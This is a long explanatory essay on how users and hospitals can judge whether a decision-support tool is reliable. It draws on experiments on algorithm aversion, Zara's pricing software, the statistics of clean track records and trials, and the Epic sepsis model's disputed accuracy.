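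The software is then right on 18 of the first 20 days. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the weight on each value of p by the probability of getting that record from software with that accuracy, which is proportional to p¹⁸(1 − p)². The product is proportional to p¹⁹(1 − p)³, which gives a Beta(20,4) distribution. She can get the same result by starting as if she had already seen two right predictions and two wrong ones, then adding 18 and 2 to get 20 and 4. Her new estimate of the software's accuracy is 20/24, or 83%. She should still be fairly unsure, since 95% of the distribution lies between 66% and 95%.

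One more correct prediction would raise her estimate to 84%, while one more error would lower it to 80%. An error moves the estimate five times as far as a success because she expected a success. Losing confidence sharply after an error is therefore not irrational in itself.

She also has to compare the software with her own judgement. Suppose her guesses were right on 15 of the same 20 days. The same counting gives her 17/24, or 71%, so she should follow the software. If the software were wrong on the next two days and she were right on both, it would still lead by 77% to 73%.

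### Losing faith in algorithms, and preferring them

People often give up on an algorithm sooner than this, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played an admissions officer and used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict each MBA student's performance percentile within the class. Some first saw how a statistical model did on 15 practice forecasts, some saw how they did themselves, and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

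The model's estimates were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

Across the experiments, people who had watched the model mostly bet on the human forecaster, and their beliefs about the model's accuracy were not the main reason. In the admissions experiment, participants who had seen no results guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had seen both sets of results guessed 37%, which was closer to the true figure of about 18%. They estimated their own success rate at 32%, though it was about 14%, so on average they still rated the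 model above themselves.

Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues help to explain this. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. The café manager would make the same mistakes if she counted the software's errors but not her own, or if she required the software to be clearly better before she followed it.

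The effect was modest in the largest experiment. Among people who expected the model to predict perfectly more often than they would, 55% of those who had watched it make predictions chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Rejecting the model also cost people little in the admissions task, where choosing it earned them an extra 40 cents on average.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured the weight each participant put on the advice:

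(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who changes an estimate from 143 pounds to 152 after seeing advice of 163 has moved 9/20 of the way to the advice, which is a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

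The findings are compatible because the participants differed in whether they had seen how the algorithm performed. Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had not seen any results either, and they too chose the model more often than the human. People preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, but this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Expertise weakened it too. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

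Most users of decision-support systems are closer to the averse group. They are experienced, they compare the system with their own judgement, and they see its errors accumulate. Giving them some control over the output may help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

But having to correct a system can make it seem less accurate. In Honeycutt and colleagues' object-detection task, participants who corrected the boxes that the system drew around objects rated it less accurate than did those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although its accuracy was the same for both groups. Telling participants that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. In the text-sorting task, where the right correction was partly a matter of opinion,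 making corrections did not lower the ratings.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users may also have an accuracy figure from the vendor. Suppose a vendor reports that its system was right in 900 of 1,000 test cases, but a user sees it get only 12 of 20 right. If the user gives the vendor's cases the same weight as their own, the estimate is 912/1,020, or 89%, so the user's experience barely changes the vendor's figure of 90%. If the user doubts that the test cases resemble their own and counts them as only ten cases (nine right and one wrong), the estimate is 21/30, or 70%. Both estimates can be rational, because the right weight depends on how relevant the test was and how honestly the vendor ran it, which a user often cannot check.

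Both a system's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe affect how much they rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate, and another in which they relied more on systems they had observed to be more accurate. One of the cited studies, by Ming Yin and colleagues (2019), varied both and found that the effect of stated accuracy can depend on the accuracy people observe.

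People who are not told how accurate a model is may greatly overestimate its accuracy. In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six exactly right. Telling them the model's actual accuracy in advance might have reduced their disappointment, though the experiments did not test this.

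### Zara's managers and the wrong measure of success

The café manager knows what counts as a correct prediction, but a user who measures success by the wrong outcome can learn to distrust a good system. Something like this seems to have happened at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, with software that recommended clearance prices. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Caro, who had helped develop the software, and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca later studied its use over seven sales campaigns, from winter 2010 to winter 2013 (*Believing in Analytics*, 2023).

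In each country, one manager set the prices every week and could override the software. Managers' incentive pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. But in winter 2010, managers for countries where Zara owned the shops followed only 61% of recommendations, and managers for franchise countries followed 46%. When they overrode the software, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. The software's median recommended markdown was zero, while the managers' median markdown was about 20%.

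Before the software arrived, managers tracked how many weeks the remaining stock would take to sell at the current rate, and cut the price if it would not sell out before the sale ended. The software instead maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and would sell 70 at €50 or all 100 at €30. The higher price is better for revenue because it brings in €3,500 rather than €3,000. But a manager who judges a price by how much stock it clears will see 30 unsold coats and wrongly conclude that the recommendation was bad, and more results like this would strengthen that conclusion.

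The data fit this explanation. The probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week that the stock would take to sell. Managers of Zara's own shops also overrode the software more often when they had more prices to set, possibly because they went back to their old habit of merging price categories to simplify the job. Franchise managers with more prices to set overrode it slightly less often.

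In summer 2011, Zara added clearance revenue to the display, as a percentage of the initial stock's full-price value. If the 100 coats were originally priced at €100 each, revenue of €3,500 would appear as 35. This had no detectable effect on how often managers followed the software. In summer 2012, Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier, so that managers could see whether 35 was good. Adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points among franchise managers relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

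Zara changed the display for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the managers of Zara's own shops as a comparison group. However, those managers had helped to improve the display and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, had already begun to consider the revenue measure. Anything else that changed only for the franchises in 2012 could also have contributed to the rise. The franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 5. Some of that difference is probably regression to the mean, since extreme groups tend to move back towards the average anyway.

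Even the second display did not show managers what the prices they had rejected would have earned. It gave them no record of the software's accuracy, so they could not do the café manager's calculation. It probably affected managers by changing which results they paid attention to.

### Showing the tool's earnings beside the user's

A laboratory experiment tested a display of the tool's record. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had 609 online participants run an imaginary bread shop and order loaves each day before they knew the demand. For 30 rounds, all but a control group entered an order, saw an AI tool's recommendation, and chose between the two. Some participants got only the recommendation, some also got one of three kinds of explanation, and some saw the tool's cumulative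 profit beside their own.

Participants who saw the profits side by side ended with an average trust of 4.84 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 for those who saw only the recommendation. The three groups with explanations averaged between 3.93 and 4.33, not reliably different from the recommendation-only group. But participants who saw the profits followed the tool in 48% of rounds, compared with 45% for those who saw only the recommendation, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers recruited the group that saw the profits four months after the others, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gain in trust.

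Variable demand made the results harder to interpret. Demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for half the participants, and between 50 and 950 for the other half. With the wider range, even an order in the middle would miss demand by 225 loaves on average. Always following the tool would have raised profits by 27% when demand was highly variable, but by only 3% when it was steady. Yet participants trusted the tool one point less when demand was highly variable. They followed it more often than participants with steady demand did (48% of rounds, compared with 38%), but less often as the rounds went on.

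Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the tool by how closely each order matched the next day's demand, although it was meant to maximise profit over time. Zara's managers made a similar mistake when they judged prices by unsold stock.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Zara's managers and the bread-shop participants saw results, but Jones and colleagues tested what people learn about an AI assistant without seeing any. In their first two experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer each time. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, which was about a question the student had been unsure of, it always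 disagreed with the student.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Accuracy estimate from a Beta(2,2) prior and this record | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Students who adopted its fifth answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
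| 4 right | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 right | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| None right | 25% | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. With feedback, students learned, but less than they should have by the Beta(2,2) benchmark. Their stated confidence in their own answer to the fifth question implied about a 60% chance of being right, so by that benchmark they should have followed only the assistant with the perfect record.

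Following the assistant after four errors would have been reasonable for some of the students if they had started with a stronger prior. Someone who began as if they had already seen nine right answers and one wrong one would still estimate its accuracy at 9/14, or 64%, after those errors. The assistant also gave arguments for its answers, which could persuade a student regardless of its record.

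A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. Students were harder to persuade this time because the last question was one they had already answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer on the assistant's advice if it had always been right until then, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference consistent with chance.

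Some students in this experiment got only a one-line hint giving the supposed answer, which is closer to the output of a secret decision-support system than a persuasive conversation is. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%, respectively. Feedback therefore helped students judge both bare recommendations and persuasive conversations.

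Students without feedback could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded them in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who resisted its false arguments did not become more wary of it later.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. In the first disagreement, participants sided with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time. By the last question, they followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right, but only 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Errors therefore reduced reliance on the AI more than reliance on human advisers.

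This agrees with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that errors damage confidence in machines more than in people. But in the first experiment, people also relied too much on a machine after it had failed repeatedly. They were unsure of their own answers and the assistant argued well, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw only a model's numbers. A commercial system is unlikely to be wrong every time, but it could be consistently wrong for one group of patients or products, and users might never notice without feedback on those cases.

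### When results can teach

Users can learn from results if they see the outcomes quickly, can tell whether the recommendation caused them, and can compare the system fairly with the alternative. The café manager can do all of this, but many users of decision-support systems cannot.

Mortgage lenders may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. The results of financial and career advice may also take years to appear. When an employer rejects a candidate on a system's recommendation, nobody sees how well that candidate would have done the job. Some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a decisive answer.

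In medicine, the outcome may be quick and visible, but its cause may be hard to determine. If a doctor treats a patient after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, the treatment may have prevented sepsis, or the patient may never have been developing it. Similarly, in business, a product can sell badly at the recommended price because of factors such as the weather or a competitor's sale.

A comparison between the user and the system is fair only if both are scored on the same cases by the same measure. Users can do this by writing down their own answer before they see the recommendation, as the bread-shop participants did, and scoring both answers once the outcome is known. For some decisions, they would also have to follow the system for a while even when they disagree with it, which is one reason for a manager to require its use during a trial. A shop can test prices this way at little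 cost, but a hospital cannot withhold treatment from patients just to find out whether the system was right about them.

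## What a record of good results can and cannot prove

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without knowing for certain why it works. They rely on both drugs because of their results, and in 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge opaque software the same way. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, his view is that medical knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, so careful testing of whether something works matters more than an explanation of how. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrences, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

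### The case for trusting a reliable process

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied it to computer simulations under the name "computational reliabilism", and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medical AI. In one of their examples, an oncologist who cannot follow how a program calculates a chemotherapy dose still has good grounds to believe the dose is right, provided the program is reliable. Four kinds of evidence can show that it is: checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and the judgement of experts.

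Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace this evidence. Developers often try to make a complex model transparent by adding a second program to show how the first reached its result, for instance by highlighting part of a photograph of a mole. The doctor then has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against add-on explanations, but it does not apply to a formula like the Narx Score, which a clinician can work out by hand.

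The argument is a much better defense of opacity than of secrecy. Durán and Jongsma mention corporate secrecy but set it aside as a separate problem. When a model is secret, the vendor holds most of the evidence that Durán and Jongsma list, and the customer has mainly the model's history of use. That history is not enough, because, as Durán (2025) writes in *Beyond transparency*, reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A reliable program would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

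Durán's example of an impressive but worthless result comes from a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On about 1,850 identity photographs, it had an AUROC of 0.95, which means it had a 95% chance of ranking a random criminal above a random non-criminal. Durán objects that developers can manufacture such a figure through their choice of data and settings, and that facial features give no grounds for believing someone is a criminal.

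A model can also be right for the wrong reasons. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the model learned to tell the collections apart, partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Vandenburgh compares such cases to reading the time from a stopped clock, which doesn't give knowledge even when the clock happens to be right.

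Reliabilists can reply that bad reasons matter only if they make a model less accurate in use. For a customer, the dispute is largely about where the test cases come from. Testing on more X-rays from the same two collections would never have exposed the shortcut, but testing on X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from a single hospital might well have done so, without anyone inspecting the model's internals.

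Even a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. If a program predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma use this example to show that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) add that a program recommending chemotherapy may contain a hidden judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. A track record that counts only survival would not reveal that judgement.

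Durán and Jongsma, who defend the use of black boxes, wrote in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that doctors should at least understand the input data and be able to assess whether an output is reasonable. Doctors cannot do this when a vendor withholds its model's inputs, so even this standard requires more than some vendors disclose.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a hospital has used a dosing program on 300 patients without a single dangerous recommendation. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean cases, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended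 this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported series of operations with no deaths or complications.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time needed at 50 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1,600 years |

The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare options. A new tool with no failures in 100 cases has an upper limit of 3%, while an old tool with 20 failures in 1,000 cases has an estimated rate of 2%. A manager who compared these two numbers would prefer the old tool, although the new one has the better record so far.

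Other evidence can lower the limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend using all the available information instead of pretending to have none. If the hospital could justify counting what it knew about the program as 1,000 earlier clean cases, the limit would fall from 1% to about 0.23%. Knowing how the vendor built and tested the program could justify this, but a secretive vendor withholds that information.

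A good record also proves less if the results aren't independent. A lender that made 300 loans in a boom year and had no defaults has learned little about how those borrowers would fare in a recession, when many could default at once.

### Small improvements and rare disasters

A customer usually wants to know whether a tool is better than the alternative, which takes far more cases than many pilots include. If doctors are right 87% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a tool, a hospital could compare one group of cases with the tool and another without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many cases in each group:

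n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.87, the result is 7.85 × 0.2031/0.0009, or about 1,770 cases per group. Telling 90% from 80% takes only about 200 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Comparing the tool alone with the doctor alone can take fewer cases, because both can judge the same ones. If exactly one of them is right in 7% of cases, about 600 cases in total are enough to detect a three-point difference.

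A low risk of rare disasters is even harder to prove, as driverless car testing shows. According to RAND, an American research organisation, human drivers in the United States had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless car could demonstrate a lower rate with about 3.9 million injury-free miles. Deaths are some 70 times rarer, at 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's calculation that demonstrating a lower death rate would take 275 million miles without a death.

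Waymo's driverless taxis passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That total, for the whole fleet, was still short of RAND's figure. The company also cannot simply add up the miles, because every software update could invalidate earlier experience, as Koopman points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

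Aircraft software may have to meet a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining bugs take longer and longer to find. For one program, Butler and Finelli used a model to predict that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough, and that the last bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

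A hospital that fears a one-in-a-million fatal dose needs protection that does not depend on the model's track record. It could, for example, enforce a fixed maximum dose outside the vendor's model. The hospital can check that limit directly, even if the model stays secret.

### Outcomes that nobody sees, and outcomes that the tool changes

These calculations assume that someone can see whether each recommendation was right. A lender can see this only for the applicants it approves. If its system approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of those 600 repay, the vendor can truthfully advertise that 95% of approvals were correct. But nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the system was right about 970 of the 1,000 applicants, and if all would have, it was right about only 570. Its accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 57% to 97%, and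 collecting the same kind of data on more applicants would not narrow that range.

The lender can estimate how many of the system's rejections are mistakes by approving a random sample of the applicants it would reject. If 10 of 40 such applicants repay their loans, about a quarter of the rejections were probably mistakes. The test costs the lender whatever it loses on the other 30 loans.

In a hospital, acting on a correct alert can make the alert look false, so a tool can appear less accurate as nurses prevent more crises. Suppose a tool warns that 200 patients are about to deteriorate and is right about 100 of them. Nurses respond and prevent 60 of those 100 crises, so the hospital's records show 40 crises after 200 alerts. The tool's positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) appears to be 20%, although it was actually 50%.

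The error can also go the other way. An alert may prompt doctors to order tests that uncover mild cases they would have missed in other patients. Both errors can affect any sepsis alert, including the Epic sepsis model, which many American hospitals have used.

Past treatment can distort a model's training data. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept many of them alive. The prediction was accurate for patients who got that care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put people with asthma in danger.

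### Records that flatter

Vendors often choose which measure to publish, and a useless tool can have high accuracy. Vandenburgh notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never detects it will nearly always be right. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of them ill, a tool that flags nobody is correct for 980, an accuracy of 98%. A tool that catches 15 of the 20 but wrongly flags 50 healthy people is correct for 945, a lower accuracy of 94.5%.

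Choosing which sites to report can just as easily make a tool look more accurate than it is. If a tool is right 80% of the time everywhere, and the vendor tests it on 100 cases at each of ten hospitals, chance alone will spread the results with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The best three hospitals will average about 84%, and a brochure that mentions only those three will mislead buyers even though every number in it is correct.

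Luck also produces impressive records when there are enough candidates. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin flips, we should expect one of them to get all ten right, because each has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A customer who meets only that person sees a perfect record and none of the 1,023 failures. Something similar happens when unsuccessful vendors leave the market, or when one vendor tries hundreds of versions of a model on the same test data and sells the one that scores best. The remedy is to test the winner on new cases, since a lucky guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten flips right.

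### When the population or the software changes

A record from one population may not apply to another. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that whether the doctor or the system is more reliable can depend on the patient group. For instance, a system might be right for 92% of adults and 70% of children, while a doctor is right for 88% of both. If one patient in ten is a child, the system is better overall, at 89.8%, but a children's hospital should not buy it.

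IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did not transfer well between countries. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, although reports suggest that IBM exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement shows why a hospital should want a test on its own patients, although it does not prove that Watson was wrong.

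Populations also change over time, which researchers call drift. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that learns to diagnose severe cancer whenever a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the risk falls, but the model keeps making the same diagnosis, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. Most of them will probably do well afterwards, and their cases will count as successes in the model's record.

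Cumulative figures can hide drift even when the errors are visible. A tool that was right in 900 of its first 1,000 cases and in only 60 of the next 100 still has a lifetime accuracy of 87%. The customer would notice the problem much sooner by looking at the latest 100 cases separately.

Vendors update models partly to correct for drift, but each update makes the track record weaker evidence about the system now in use. Suppose a hospital has 300 cases without an error, and the vendor changed the model after case 100 and again after case 200. Only the last 100 cases come from the current version, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the error rate instead of 1%. If the vendor did not announce the changes, the hospital will not know that the 1% figure is wrong.

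An update can do harm even if it makes the model more accurate. Hatherley cites experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted what users had learned about a system, and the joint performance of user and system dropped until the users adjusted. Suppose a tool is right about everyone except children, who make up 10% of patients. A doctor who is right 80% of the time learns to ignore the tool for children and follow it for everyone else, so together they are right 98% of the time. After an update, the tool is right about children but wrong about pregnant women, who make up 5% of patients. Its accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%. But the doctor, unaware of the change, still ignores the tool for children and follows its wrong answers for pregnant women, so their joint accuracy falls to 93%.

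### Tests that repair some of the damage

In a silent-mode test, the customer runs the system on live cases but hides its output from users until the outcomes are known. Nurses cannot respond to an alert they never see, so the hospital in the earlier example would record all 100 crises and measure the correct value of 50%. If the hospital also chooses the patients, the period and the measure in advance, the vendor has little chance to select flattering results.

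A silent-mode test must include enough events, not just enough patients. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a hospital has to follow 5,000 patients to see 100 such events. If the tool catches 80 of them, the margin of error on that 80% is still about eight percentage points either way. Even during a silent test, doctors' ordinary care will prevent some of the events that the tool predicts, and a lender will not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The test also cannot show what users will do with the recommendations.

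The customer has to show recommendations in some cases and withhold them in others, at random, to find out whether they improve outcomes. Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial can reveal overtreatment. If doctors with the tool diagnose many more cancers than doctors without it, but just as many patients die in both groups, the extra diagnoses may have led to surgery without saving anyone, even if the tool's accuracy figures look excellent.

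A hospital can randomise by patient or by doctor. If it randomises by patient, doctors may apply what they learn from the tool to patients for whom they do not see its output, which makes the tool's effect look smaller. Randomising by doctor avoids this but requires a larger trial, because one doctor's cases tend to resemble each other. If each doctor treats 30 patients and 5% of the variation in results is between doctors, the trial must be larger by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. Each group then needs about 4,340 cases instead of 1,770, which requires 145 doctors per group.

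A trial of a decision-support tool should compare people who use the tool with people who do not, and ideally with the tool alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that reported results for all three. People with the tool did best in only 16. Evidence that a vendor's tool beats unaided experts therefore does not show that experts using the tool will do better than the tool alone, or even better than they did without it.

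McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, and randomised which recommendation algorithm each person received. The best results came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. With its help, participants outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. A customer choosing between two tools could therefore pick the wrong one by comparing only how accurate each is on its own.

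A trial tests only the version that users had at the time. If the vendor updates its model every three months, a year-long trial will mix the results of several versions, and the latest may have only a few weeks of data. The customer can ask the vendor to freeze the model during the trial, and the customer can then run each later version in silent mode before users see its output.

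## A case followed through: the Epic sepsis model, 2018 to 2026

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that makes organs fail. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early signs, such as a fast heart rate, also occur in many patients without sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of more than 325 million patients, released a model to warn hospital staff before sepsis developed. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by June 2021, when independent researchers published the first peer-reviewed test.

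Every 15 minutes, the model turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other recorded data into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Version 1 was a logistic regression, like Bamboo Health's Overdose Risk Score. Epic built it from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

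### How the model spread

Many hospitals had been screening for sepsis with the SIRS criteria, a short checklist of signs of inflammation. In Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians complained that the checklist was too broad, since even women in labour could meet the criteria. They wrote that the new model identified more patients correctly and triggered fewer alerts. Epic did not charge for the model, which ran inside the record system its customers already used.

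Epic also paid some of these customers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a July 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT. Under an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017, hospitals that started using Epic's predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and some received up to $1 million. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary. Members had to use a sepsis prediction model, but it could be another vendor's or one they had built. The honor roll was still running in August 2026, when Epic announced that year's members (Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026)).

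The payments make the number of adopters weak evidence of quality. Some hospitals may have turned on Epic's model without testing it first, because it was free and helped them qualify for a payment. A hospital choosing a sepsis tool in 2020 might have assumed that many of the hundreds already using Epic's had tested it.

### What customers could see

The model was less secret than its reputation suggests. Epic told MedCity News that hospital administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). Clinicians could hover over a score to see what had gone into it, and Epic gave hospitals a "validation utility" for testing the model on their own patients.

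Outsiders could see much less, because Epic's documents on how it built and tested its models are on a website that only customers can open. Researchers at customer hospitals could study the tools but could not disclose proprietary information, and some worried that publishing bad results would complicate their employer's relationship with Epic (*Health record company pays hospitals* (2021)). A hospital that found a problem therefore had no easy way to warn others. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that no one had to report to a central body when faulty AI harmed a patient.

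*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), a preprint from a group of five hospitals, found the model moderately accurate and better than the warning score those hospitals were using.

### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

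That 12% is the model's positive predictive value (PPV), and it follows from three other numbers. The sensitivity *s* (the share of septic stays flagged) is 0.33, the specificity *c* (the share of other stays not flagged) is 0.83, and the prevalence π (the share of all stays with sepsis) is 0.066. Then

PPV = *s*π / [*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)].

In 1,000 stays, 66 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 159 of the other 934, or 17%. So 22 of the 181 alerts are correct, or 12%.

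The PPV is low partly because sepsis is uncommon. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of 33%. At Michigan's prevalence, the specificity would have to rise to almost 98% for even half the alerts to be correct. A patient with an alert had only a 12% risk of sepsis, compared with the average of 6.6%.

Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model correctly flagged. Wong and colleagues found that it flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics. The hospital would have had to review about 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

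So many false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which staff become slower to respond to alerts or stop reading them. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. Epic's system alerted staff two or three times a day that he might be septic, and the nurses worried each time that they were failing him. When seven out of eight alerts are false, a nurse who dismisses one is usually right, which makes it easier to dismiss the next. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors ignored the alerts and some hospitals turned them off.

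### A model that followed the doctors

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened. Andrew Wong told MedCity News that a model trained this way learns to predict who will be billed for sepsis, which is not the same as who develops it. His colleague Karandeep Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was imprecise and of little clinical use (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

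Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the order raises the model's score at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 12:55. This counts as 40 minutes' warning from the model, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

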